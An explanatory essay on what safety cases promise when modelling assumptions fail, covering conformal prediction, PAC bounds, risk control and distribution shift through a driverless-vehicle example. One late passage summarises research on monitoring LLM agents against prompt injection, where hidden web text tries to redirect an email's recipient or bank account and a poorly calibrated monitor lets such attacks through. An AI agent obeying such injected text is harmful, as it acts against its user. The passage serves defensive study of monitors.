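# What Safety Cases Should Promise When Their Modelling Assumptions Turn Out False

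## What a safety case promises and where assumptions enter

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Its reader is usually a decision-maker, such as a regulator or a manager who has to approve a deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The practice has since spread to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and, in the last few years, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

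The strongest evidence in a safety case is often a mathematical guarantee, and a guarantee about a physical system always rests on assumptions about the world. Some of those assumptions will turn out false. The person who approved the system relied on what the safety case promised, and somebody then has to work out how much of that promise still holds.

### Claims, evidence and argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, divide a case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of the observations, measurements and experiments that directly justify some of the claims. The argument connects claims and evidence in steps, each establishing a parent claim from the claims or evidence below it, up to one top claim about the whole system.

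An invented example makes this concrete. A company wants to run a small driverless delivery vehicle in one town. It drives slowly on ordinary streets, among parked cars, cyclists and people stepping off the kerb. A camera films the road ahead, and a piece of machine-learning software, the obstacle detector, reports whether something is in the way. An assessor has certified that the detector misses at most 10% of obstacle scenes, an obstacle scene being a short stretch of driving with something in the vehicle's path. The engineers got the figure by running the detector on scenes they had recorded in the town and labelled by hand, together with a statistical proof that carries the result over to new scenes. (Ten per cent would be a poor figure for a detector working alone. It keeps the arithmetic easy.)

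The safety case's top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe to deliver parcels in this town. It depends on the claims that the detector misses at most 10% of obstacle scenes, that the vehicle stops in time whenever the detector reports an obstacle, and that at such low speeds the remaining misses cause serious injury rarely enough to be acceptable. The recorded scenes and the proof support the first of these claims, and braking tests and collision data support the other two. The argument is the reasoning that the three claims together are enough to establish the top claim. If the claim about misses fails, the top claim is no longer supported, even if the brakes work well.

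Bloomfield and Rushby explain why a company can't establish a vehicle's safety just by driving it around. If a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the odds that it will run another $n$ hours without failing are about even. For a commercial aircraft, the tolerable rate of catastrophic failure is about one in $10^9$ hours of flight, so testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. Confidence at that level has to come partly from reasoning about how the system works, and that reasoning needs premises. Bloomfield and Rushby add that identifying the premises about the environment is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the engineering.

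### From the proof to the street

Here, an assumption is a condition on the world, the data or the system that must be true for a guarantee to apply to the system actually in use. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) gives a formal account for cyber-physical systems, which are computers that sense and act on the physical world. It defines a configuration $u = (w, e, m, x)$, where $w$ is the real system, $e$ is the environment it operates in, $m$ is the model that engineers analyse, and $x$ is the material they use in that analysis, such as training data and calibration records.

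Li and colleagues then separate two kinds of guarantee. An abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$ is a property of the model and its data, and a proof can establish it without anybody going outdoors. An operational guarantee $G$ is a property of the real system in its real environment. An assumption $A$ connects them:

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \land (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". If the model and its data satisfy the abstract guarantee, and the assumption holds for this pairing of model and world, then the real system satisfies the operational guarantee.

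For the delivery vehicle, $\hat{G}$ is the claim the engineers proved, that the detector misses at most 10% on new scenes from the same source as the recordings. $G$ is the claim the company cares about, that the miss rate is at most 10% on the town's streets. $A$ is the assumption that scenes on the streets have the same statistical make-up as the recordings, which Li and colleagues call "no distribution shift". They require that an assumption could be true and could be false. "The environment behaves reasonably" does not qualify, because no observation could count as violating it.

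Now suppose that $A$ is false. The left-hand side of the formula is then false, because one of its two parts is. In logic, an if-then statement with a false if-part is true whatever its then-part is, so the formula is still true and the proof is still valid, but we can no longer use it to conclude $G$. The formula holds whether the vehicle misses 4% of obstacles or 40%.

When the assumption is false, the proof is still correct but no longer supports the 10% figure. This does not mean that the vehicle is dangerous. If the proof is sound and the vehicle misses more than 10% of obstacles by a margin that bad luck cannot explain, then the assumption must be false. However, a good record on the street does not show that the assumption is true.

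### A hypothesis that failed

An unusually clear example of this came from theoretical computer science in October 2026. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false for $n$ variables satisfies a given logical formula built from clauses of three variables each. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis: for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm that solves 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. Nobody could prove it, but researchers used it as a premise to derive many theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem is hard". One of them concerns cliques, which are groups of points in a network that all link to one another. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm finds a clique of $k$ points among $n$ in time $f(k)\,n^{o(k)}$ for any function $f$, so the obvious method of trying every group of $k$ points is close to the best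 possible.

On 26 October OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. Because $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, the exponent eventually falls below $cn$ for any fixed $c > 0$. Within a day, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second refutation, using a separate algorithm that one of the company's internal models had discovered.

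The clique theorem has the same form as the formula of Li and colleagues, with the hypothesis in the place of $A$. Its proof is still correct, but the theorem is no longer a reason to believe that finding cliques is hard, though it does not suggest that finding them is easy either. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote for the blog Computational Complexity two days after the announcement, makes the general point that the failure of the hypothesis does not make its consequences false. For some well-known problems, such as planning the shortest round trip through a set of cities, the new algorithm brings no improvement.

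Even for 3-SAT, nothing has changed in practice so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate when the algorithm improves on trying every possibility. The version that achieves the announced bound does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input of that size. Anyone who relied on 3-SAT being slow has lost the argument that it is slow, but this algorithm does not make it faster in practice.

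A false assumption can do more damage when the implication runs both ways. Another popular conjecture concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of $n$ that add up to zero. It held that no algorithm beats $n^2$ steps by any fixed power, and researchers had shown some 15 to 20 other problems to be equivalent to 3SUM in this respect. Anthropic found an algorithm that takes about $n^{1.9992}$ steps. Because of the equivalence, the corresponding conjectures for all of those problems are false too. The formula for safety guarantees runs in one direction only, so a failed assumption leaves open whether the vehicle is safe, just as the question about the clique problem remains open.

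In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch reported that the 3SUM conjecture had proved false and included a text he had written two years earlier describing both conjectures as widely believed. He had based that description on many people's failure to find faster algorithms and on his own opinion. Many assumptions in safety cases have much the same support, in that people have looked for problems and not found any yet. Gasarch also proposed conjecturing something weaker (say, that no algorithm takes fewer than $n^{1.5}$ steps) and accepting the weaker conclusions that follow. He joked that this would last until an AI found an algorithm taking $n^{1.499999}$ steps. A safety engineer can likewise assume less about the streets and claim less about the detector, though the weaker assumption can fail too.

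### How an assumption comes to be false

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was already false when it was proposed in 1999, but people learned this only in October 2026. The delivery vehicle's 10% guarantee can also rest on an assumption that was false from the start. For example, the crew that recorded the scenes may have kept to the main roads, while the vehicle spends most of its day in back lanes. The guarantee would then never have applied. Comparing this week's driving with last week's would not reveal the problem, because nothing has changed. Somebody has to compare the streets the vehicle uses with the recordings, preferably before it enters service.

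An assumption about a town can also be true on the day of approval and false by winter, because the sun sits lower or a hire company has left electric scooters on the pavements. The safety case was still sound when the assessor signed it. This is one reason safety engineers treat the case as a document for the whole life of a system, from early design to decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on safety cases for AI models because it concentrates on the moment of deployment.

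A safety case can also depend on an assumption that nobody wrote down. The engineers recorded their scenes with a clean lens, and the proof depends on the lens staying clean. Such a condition may have been false all along or may fail later, but no one has the job of checking it, and readers of the case cannot see it. In a survey of 104 papers, Li and colleagues found that researchers seldom state their assumptions about sensing and perception, even where safety plainly depends on them. They cite one exception, a proof whose safety guarantee holds only if at most $k$ of any $m$ consecutive measurements go missing. An engineer can check that condition against a log file, which is much easier than checking that "the camera works".

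### Defeaters

In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or poorly supported. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case contains the claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater, which begins with "unless", is that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. The sources of defeaters listed in the paper include incorrect assumptions and gaps in what the safety case covers about its context.

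*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sets out the usual classification of defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a week of test drives in which the detector missed a quarter of all obstacles. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as carelessness by the people who labelled the recorded scenes. An undercutting defeater challenges the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, if the streets no longer resemble the recordings, the conclusion does not follow even if the labels and the proof are correct. A failed modelling assumption is normally an undercutting defeater, which helps to explain why it is easy to overlook, since someone who rechecks the data and the mathematics will find no errors in either.

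Under the rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim counts as unsupported while a defeater affecting it is outstanding, and so does every claim above it. The case is complete only when its authors have either refuted each defeater or openly accepted it as a residual doubt, a known doubt that remains after all the planned work. "Unsupported" is weaker than "false", and it is the right word here for the same reason as with the clique theorem.

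The rule is demanding for a system that operates in a changing place. The company can refute "unless the labels are wrong" once, by checking the labels, but refuting "unless the streets change" in the spring does not settle the matter, because the streets may change in the autumn. A bare 10% figure is therefore not enough for the person who approves the vehicle. In the safety case, the company must also specify in advance which streets, hours and weather the claim covers (its scope), how anyone would find out that the streets had stopped matching the recordings (detection), and what the vehicle does once they no longer match (fallback).

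## What conformal prediction, PAC bounds and risk control assume

The 10% figure for the delivery vehicle has to come from a statistical method. The usual candidates are conformal prediction, the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds of learning theory, and a newer group of techniques called risk control. Each uses a finite set of recorded scenes to support a statement about unrecorded ones. These methods assume almost nothing about the detector, which can be a neural network whose workings no one understands. They assume more about the data and how engineers handle it, and "no distribution shift" is only one of these assumptions.

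### Split conformal prediction

In split conformal prediction, engineers build a system with one part of their data and calibrate it with another. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the general recipe. For the delivery vehicle it could go like this:

1. Train the detector on one set of recordings, then leave it alone.
2. Choose a score that is high when the detector responds weakly to an obstacle. One minus the detector's confidence will do, so that a van in plain view scores near 0 and a cyclist in deep shadow scores near 1.
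3. Compute the score for $n = 999$ obstacle scenes that played no part in the training.
4. Sort these scores and take the one in position $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerable miss rate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 900.
5. On the street, report an obstacle whenever the score is at most $\hat q$.

The output of the general method is a prediction set, meaning all the answers that the threshold does not rule out, and coverage is the probability that this set contains the true answer. Here the set contains "obstacle" whenever the score is at most $\hat q$, so a miss is an obstacle scene that scores higher. If $S_{1000}$ is the score of the next obstacle scene on the street, the guarantee is

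$$P(S_{1000} \le \hat q) \ge 0.9.$$

The proof assumes that the 1,000 scenes (999 old, one new) are exchangeable, meaning their joint probability is the same whatever order they come in. The vehicle misses the new scene only if at least 900 calibration scores are strictly smaller than the new score. In any list of 1,000 numbers, at most 100 can have 900 or more of the others strictly below them. Exchangeability makes the new scene's score equally likely to be anywhere in the list, so the chance that it is one of them is at most 100/1,000.

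The "+1" in step 4 counts the new scene and matters most when data are scarce. With only eight calibration scenes, $k$ would be 9. Because there is no ninth score, the vehicle would have to report an obstacle everywhere.

The argument does not depend on the quality of the detector, and Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that coverage holds even for a model that fits the data extremely badly. A detector that gave every scene a random score would also meet the guarantee by reporting an obstacle in about 90% of all scenes, including empty roads, so the vehicle would hardly move. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes a medical equivalent, in which a program reaches 90% coverage by returning both possible diagnoses nine times out of ten and a single wrong one the tenth time. The 10% figure does not measure false alarms,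 so a safety case needs a separate claim about them.

The 90% guarantee is also limited for anyone approving one particular vehicle, because it averages over both the next street scene and the draw of the 999 calibration scenes. The company draws only one calibration set and keeps the threshold it gives.

How far off might that threshold be? Suppose that the scenes are independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability, and that no two scores tie. Replace each score by the fraction of all obstacle scenes that score no higher. These fractions are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the detector's true coverage is the 900th smallest of 999 of them. That quantity follows a Beta(900, 100) distribution, with mean 0.9 and standard deviation

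$$\sqrt{\frac{900 \times 100}{1000^2 \times 1001}} \approx 0.0095,$$

or 0.95 percentage points. So nearly half of all companies that follow the recipe correctly will have a detector that misses slightly more than 10%, and about one in twenty will have one that misses more than 11.6%. A company that wants 95% confidence in its own detector can buy it by moving the threshold up to about the 915th smallest score, at the cost of more false alarms.

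### PAC bounds

That last statement has the PAC form: with confidence $1-\delta$, the error is at most $\varepsilon$. The probability of drawing a misleading data set is at most $\delta$, and if the data set is not misleading, the error rate on new cases is at most $\varepsilon$.

In the simplest case, a system passes every test. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 3{,}000$, this is just under 5%, so about 3,000 clean trials support a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence.

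These trials have to be independent, they have to come from the conditions of use, and the engineers have to fix the system before the first one. Relaxing the last condition can be expensive. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) deals with certificates in the form of a function that marks out a safe region of states, where engineers may choose the function with the help of the samples. In the notation used here, it asks for

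$$N \ge \frac{5}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{4}{\delta} + d\,\ln\frac{40}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

samples, where $d$ is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of candidate functions is. For 0.1% at 95% confidence and a modest $d$ of 10, that comes to about 550,000 samples instead of 3,000. A neural network is a far more flexible object than this.

### Bounds for an aircraft's neural network

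Aviation regulators have closely studied whether such bounds could support certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss autopilot developer, produced joint reports on neural networks in 2020 and 2021. EASA called the first a major step towards defining "learning assurance", its term for the process meant to give confidence in a trained system. It also noted that the work rested on certain assumptions and one specific use case.

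The second report, in its current edition by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, gives the classical bound. With probability above $1-\delta$ over independently drawn data sets of size $N$, the gap between a network's error on those data and its error on new data is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2N/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

For a common type of network with $L$ layers and $W$ weights, $d$ grows no faster than $WL\log W$. If the unstated constant in that estimate is one, a fairly small network with a million weights in ten layers has a $d$ of about 140 million, and a gap of ten percentage points requires roughly 100 billion labelled scenes. The bound also applies only to new data that follow the correct distribution, as Cima and colleagues point out.

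Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) write in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Daedalean's follow-up for the US Federal Aviation Administration, that the classical results are usually vacuous for deep networks. The results either need too much data or allow a gap larger than the largest possible error. Newer bounds are better, but still too weak. One that they cite guarantees an accuracy above 5% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for a network that scores 65%. They recommend using complexity-based bounds to look for signs of overfitting (a network memorising its training data) and measuring actual performance with a large test.

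Balduzzi and colleagues then work out what bounds a test would give for one network in Daedalean's landing system. The network takes an image of a runway and estimates six quantities describing where the runway lies in it, each with an uncertainty. They divide each error by the network's own uncertainty and bound the mean and standard deviation of the result. With a million data points and a total failure probability of one in ten million, the true mean lies within about 0.03 of the observed one. For the horizontal position of the vanishing point, the observed mean of 0.284 gives a range from 0.255 to 0.313. The range for the standard deviation is wider, from 0.37 to 0.74 for an observed value of 0.57.

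That would be tight enough to use, but the million data points did not exist. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed, "for the sake of the example (and optimistically)", that a test set of that size would show the same errors they had seen on their validation data, which engineers normally use to choose between models. They estimated that collecting a million images at six frames per second would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 professional annotators would then need about six weeks to label them.

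The other assumptions deserve at least as much attention. The formula treats the images as independent, but images taken a sixth of a second apart on the same approach are nearly identical. The calculation also assumes the errors follow a normal distribution, but the observed errors departed from it mostly at the extremes, where unexpected errors are most dangerous for a landing system. Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out because its errors showed a clear bias, probably for lack of training data. When they divided the aircraft's possible positions relative to the runway into 1,000 boxes, only about 700 contained any training or validation data. The empty boxes were positions that are dangerous to fly in. A test set with the same gaps would not measure how the system performs on the approaches where a pilot would most want help.

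The complexity-based bounds were too loose to use, but the test-based ones were usable if somebody collected suitable data. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA now acknowledges in its guidance that the theoretical bounds are typically too loose for large networks. The paper instead proposes running the network on every point of a discretised input space and storing every deviation from the correct answer. This removes the need for a probabilistic argument when the inputs are few enough to list, which is not the case for camera images.

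### Bounding a loss instead of a miss rate

So far every miss has counted the same, though driving into a cardboard box is not like driving into a child. Conformal risk control extends the conformal argument to graded losses. Let $L_i(t)$ be the loss on scene $i$ when the alarm threshold is $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The company might assign 1 to a missed person and 0.1 to a missed box. It then chooses the smallest $t$ for which

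$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(t) + 1\right) \le \alpha,$$

and the expected loss on the next scene is at most $\alpha$. If every miss costs 1, the condition allows 99 misses among 999 scenes, and the threshold is again the 900th score.

The extra 1 in the formula is the largest loss the new scene could have. To see why this is enough, suppose the engineers already knew the new scene's loss at every threshold, and let $t^*$ be the smallest threshold that keeps the average loss over all 1,000 scenes at or below $\alpha$. The real threshold is at least as high as $t^*$, because it is set as if the new scene had the largest possible loss. If raising the threshold never increases the loss, the new scene's loss at the real threshold is no greater than its loss at $t^*$. Since $t^*$ does not depend on the order of the scenes, exchangeability implies that the new scene's expected loss at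 $t^*$ equals the expected average loss, which is at most $\alpha$.

The condition that loss never rises with the threshold fails for some ordinary designs. Suppose the vehicle has a second setting, the number of consecutive frames in which an obstacle must appear before it brakes, and the loss includes rear-end collisions after needless braking. More alarms may then increase the loss. Learn then Test, a related method, handles such cases by treating calibration as a series of hypothesis tests. The engineers list the candidate settings in advance. For each one, they test the hypothesis that its expected loss exceeds $\alpha$, and they keep only the settings for which they can reject it after correcting for the number of tests. With confidence $1-\delta$, every setting they keep has an expected loss of at most $\alpha$, so the company can pick the one with the fewest false alarms.

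The correction makes the cost of choice visible. To support a 10% miss rate at 95% confidence with 999 scenes, a single setting that the engineers fixed beforehand may miss up to 84. If they try 100 settings and use the simplest correction, which divides the 5% equally among the tests, a setting may miss only about 70. (They can avoid some of this by fixing an order of testing beforehand and stopping at the first setting that fails.)

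### What the proofs take for granted

| Method | What it guarantees | What its proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Miss probability at most $\alpha$, averaged over calibration sets | Exchangeable calibration and new scenes; a score fixed before calibration |
| PAC bound from a test | Error at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$ | Independent scenes from the distribution met in use; a system fixed before the test |
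| PAC bound from complexity | A limited gap between training error and error in use, with confidence $1-\delta$ | Independent scenes from the distribution met in use; a family of models fixed before training |
| Conformal risk control | Expected loss at most $\alpha$, averaged over calibration sets | Exchangeability; a bounded loss that never rises with the threshold |
| Learn then Test | Expected loss at most $\alpha$ for every surviving setting, with confidence $1-\delta$ | Independent scenes from the distribution met in use; a valid test for the loss; candidates and testing plan fixed beforehand |

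All of these also need correct labels. The people labelling the town's recordings will tend to overlook the same obstacles as the detector, such as a cyclist in the shadows, and those scenes never enter the calibration set as obstacle scenes. If the labellers overlook 3% of obstacle scenes and the detector misses every one of those, a 10% miss rate on the labelled obstacle scenes becomes 12.7% across all obstacle scenes. The guarantee still holds, but only for obstacles that the labellers noticed.

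Engineers can also easily spoil a calibration set by reusing it. If the detector has trained on some of the calibration scenes, their scores will be too low and the threshold will be too strict for new scenes. The proof then fails because it assumes that new scenes are interchangeable with the calibration scenes, some of which the detector has already seen. A milder version of the same mistake is to adjust the score because of the number of false alarms, then calibrate again on the same scenes. Cima and colleagues allow engineers to evaluate several models on one test set, but warn that without careful control this can invalidate the guarantee. Readers of a safety case cannot detect such reuse from the final figure, so they need a record of who opened the calibration data and when.

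Deploying the vehicle can also change the scenes it encounters. The crew presumably recorded its scenes from a car with a human driver, who slowed down when a ball rolled into the road. The driverless vehicle may not slow down, and would then be closer and moving faster when the child runs after the ball. People in the town may also learn that the vehicle always stops for them and start stepping out later. More calibration data from before the launch would not have helped in either case.

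### Averages and subgroups

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all obstacle scenes. Suppose that about 50 of the 999 calibration scenes (5%) were recorded at night, and that the detector misses the obstacle in all of them. The method allows 99 misses in total, so the detector can also miss 49 of the 949 daytime scenes, or about 5%. The overall miss rate is still below 10%, so the certificate is correct even though the vehicle can't detect obstacles at night.

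Mehrtens and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in real images. They calibrated a classifier for seven skin conditions and met the overall coverage target, but the method covered common, harmless moles more often than the target and every other condition, including melanoma, less often. They also give a hypothetical case with 95% white and 5% black patients, where 92% coverage for white patients and 62% for black patients satisfies a 90% guarantee.

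The obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately. With 50 night scenes, the threshold for night driving is the 46th smallest night score, and the guarantee then holds for night scenes. But the standard deviation of the true coverage rises from under one percentage point to about four. If the detector cannot detect objects in the dark, the night threshold will be so loose that the vehicle stops for nearly everything, though this at least reflects the detector's actual performance. The data requirement also grows quickly, since night, rain and narrow lanes can occur in any combination and each combination needs its own scenes. Mehrtens and colleagues ask whether a team with that much data should use it to improve the classifier instead.

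Splitting the scenes ever more finely cannot produce a guarantee for each individual scene. When inputs vary continuously, so that no exact scene recurs, no method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input for every possible distribution and still be informative. Take any stretch of empty road. In some possible town, a tiny fraction of obstacle scenes look just like it to the camera, so few that 999 calibration scenes almost certainly include none. The calibration data and threshold would then be the same as in the real town. To meet the guarantee in both towns, the detector must report an obstacle on this stretch at least 90% of the time, and the same argument applies to almost every other scene. Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss this impossibility in their chapter on conditional coverage, along with weaker, achievable targets such as coverage within each of a fixed set of bins. Choosing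 the bins requires a judgement about which failures matter.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) makes such a choice for agents built on large language models. These agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands with named fields, such as an email's recipient and body. An attacker may hide text on a web page to change a field against the user's wishes, so a monitor has to decide which values to let through. It is acceptable for an outside document to influence the body of an email, but it should not set the recipient or a bank account. The paper therefore sorts fields by role (among them target, credential, command and content) and uses conformal risk control to give each role its own threshold and risk budget.

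They first show that a single overall budget can allow a much higher violation rate within one role. If a role makes up a fraction $p_r$ of all fields, an overall violation rate of at most $\alpha$ guarantees only that the rate within that role is at most $\alpha/p_r$. Targets made up about 12% of fields, so an overall budget of 1% permits violations in roughly 8% of target fields. On InjecAgent, one of the two benchmarks in the study, a monitor with an overall budget of 10% had a violation rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

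With separate calibration and a 1% budget for targets, violations were between 0.0% and 0.3% across six language models. Utility, which reflects how much legitimate work survives the monitor, was only 9.4% to 14.9%. Some single-threshold methods achieved utility as high as 43%, but violations among the single-threshold methods reached 21.2%. These figures come from a diagnostic score that had access to the attacker's text, which a deployed monitor would not have. They are good evidence for calibrating by role, but much weaker evidence that a usable monitor exists.

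The study also had too little data to certify small budgets for rare roles. Conformal risk control cannot certify a budget below $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration fields, even if calibration produces no violations. Targets had between 145 and 531 calibration fields per model, enough for a 1% budget. Credentials never had more than 22 and sometimes had none, and the average smallest certifiable budget ranged from 6.7% for one model to 63.6% for another. Rahman and colleagues pool such rare roles with other high-risk ones, which brings back the averaging problem on a smaller scale. They also note that several fields from one episode may be correlated, so even these counts can overstate the evidence.

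Their violation rate is calculated over both clean and attacked fields, so it depends on how common attacks are. In the benchmarks, about 85% to 94% of the target fields were attacked. In a deployment where only 1% are attacked, a monitor could let every attack through and stay within a 1% budget.

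## How guarantees weaken when the data change

Suppose the company running the delivery vehicle adds evening rounds. The detector and its threshold stay the same, but night scenes now make up half of the obstacle scenes on the street, compared with 5% in the recordings. The detector still misses every obstacle at night and about 5% by day. The new scenes are not exchangeable with the recorded ones, so the proof behind the 10% figure no longer applies. Statisticians have several ways to work out how much of the guarantee still holds, each with its own assumption.

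### The total variation bound

The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Let $P$ describe the recorded scenes and $Q$ the scenes on the street. If night scenes still look like the recorded night scenes, and day scenes like the recorded day scenes, the event with the largest difference is "it is night". Its probability is 0.05 under $P$ and 0.5 under $Q$, so the distance is 0.45.

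A bound on coverage follows almost at once. For any given threshold, "the detector reports the obstacle" is an event like any other, so its probability under $Q$ is at most $d_{TV}$ lower than under $P$. Averaging over calibration sets gives

$$P(\text{covered on the street}) \ge 1 - \alpha - d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

Correia and Louizos (2025) prove this in a few lines in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) adds a version for a company that has only one calibration set. With confidence $1-\delta$, coverage falls by at most a further $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/2n}$, which is 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence with $n = 999$ calibration scenes.

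For the evening rounds, the bound guarantees average coverage of at least $0.9 - 0.45 = 45\%$. The true coverage is 47.4%, because the detector misses the half of the scenes that are at night and covers 900 out of 949, or 94.8%, of the rest. The bound is nearly exact, but it only guarantees a miss rate of at most 55%, which is far too weak to support the original claim of at most 10%.

The bound is nearly exact here because almost all the added probability went to scenes that the detector misses. Other shifts of the same size would do no harm. If the council painted every kerb yellow, every image would be new, the distance would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing, though the detector might work as well as ever. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, therefore measure the distance between distributions of scores instead of raw data.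 A score is computed from the scene, so this distance can never be larger and is often much smaller. But to estimate it, engineers need scores for obstacles on the street, so somebody has to label those obstacles.

The bound is also poorly suited to rare failures, because the distance adds to the failure rate instead of multiplying it. If a system is certified to fail in at most 0.1% of cases, a distance of 0.01 raises the guaranteed limit to 1.1%, eleven times as high. Barber and colleagues also prove a multiplicative bound, but it needs stronger assumptions about how the shift arises.

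The same reasoning applies when the vehicle changes the scenes it meets. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), if engineers calibrate on data collected while one system is in use and then deploy another, coverage changes by at most the distance between the data distributions that the two systems produce. Nobody can observe that distance before launching the new system.

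### Giving some scenes more weight

If the streets change slowly, last month's recordings are a better guide than last year's. Barber and colleagues let engineers give each calibration scene a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which they must fix without looking at the data. After normalisation the weights are $\tilde w_i = w_i/(1 + \sum_j w_j)$, with the remaining share going to the new scene. The threshold is then the lowest score at which the weights of all scenes scoring no higher add up to $1-\alpha$. The guarantee becomes

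$$P(S_{n+1} \le \hat q) \ge 1 - \alpha - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i \, d_{TV}(S, S^{i}),$$

where $S$ is the list of scores in order of time and $S^{i}$ is the same list with the new score and the $i$-th one swapped. When the scenes are exchangeable, all these distances are zero, and the original guarantee returns whatever the weights.

Suppose the scenes are independent and the streets drift by a distance of at most 0.0005 from each scene to the next. Under the bound, coverage can fall by up to 50 percentage points if 999 scenes have equal weights, but by at most 10 points if each scene weighs 0.99 times as much as the one after it. The unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size and make the threshold less stable. If the factor is below 0.9, the recorded scenes together carry less than 90% of the weight, so no threshold reaches 90% coverage and the vehicle has to report an obstacle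 everywhere.

Barber and colleagues tested the weighted method on 3,444 observations of electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. At a target of 90% coverage, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% and the weighted method covered 89.0%, with intervals about 7% wider. When they shuffled the observations into random order, ordinary conformal prediction covered 89.9%, which is good evidence that change over time caused the earlier shortfall.

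They suggest that a rough idea of how the data drift is enough to choose sensible weights. That may be true, but a safety case needs the resulting figure, which depends on the 0.0005. Weighting by date would not help with the evening rounds either, since all the recordings predate them. The general bound is worse than the simple one for that shift, because swapping disturbs two places in the list. For independent scenes, the usual estimate of the distances then guarantees only about 20% coverage.

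### When the change is known

The company knows how many of the scenes on its evening rounds are at night. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to use this knowledge by weighting each calibration case by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that kind of case is in use than in the calibration data. A night scene gets a weight of $0.5/0.05 = 10$ and a day scene a weight of $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.53$. With these weights, the full 90% guarantee holds for the new mix.

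Two assumptions replace exchangeability. Engineers must know the likelihood ratio, and the relation between an input and its correct answer must not have changed. For a vehicle that weights scenes only by time of day, the second assumption means that night scenes on the street must resemble the recorded night scenes, and likewise for day scenes. The ratio must also be finite. If the crew never recorded snow, reweighting the existing scenes cannot make up for the missing ones.

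Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. By a common formula, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, the 999 weighted scenes are equivalent to about 190 equally weighted ones. If every day score is below every night score, the threshold rises to the 41st lowest of the 50 night scores. The vehicle will then stop for nearly everything at night, as it does with separate calibration.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They split the data at random 5,000 times and resampled the test cases to create a known shift. Ordinary conformal prediction covered an average of 90.2% of test cases without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised the average under the shift to 90.8%, though coverage varied more between splits. The researchers could weight by the true likelihood ratio between the test and training data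 because they had created the shift themselves. A company that uses a wrong ratio loses the method's coverage guarantee, even if, as Barber and colleagues point out, the data have not changed.

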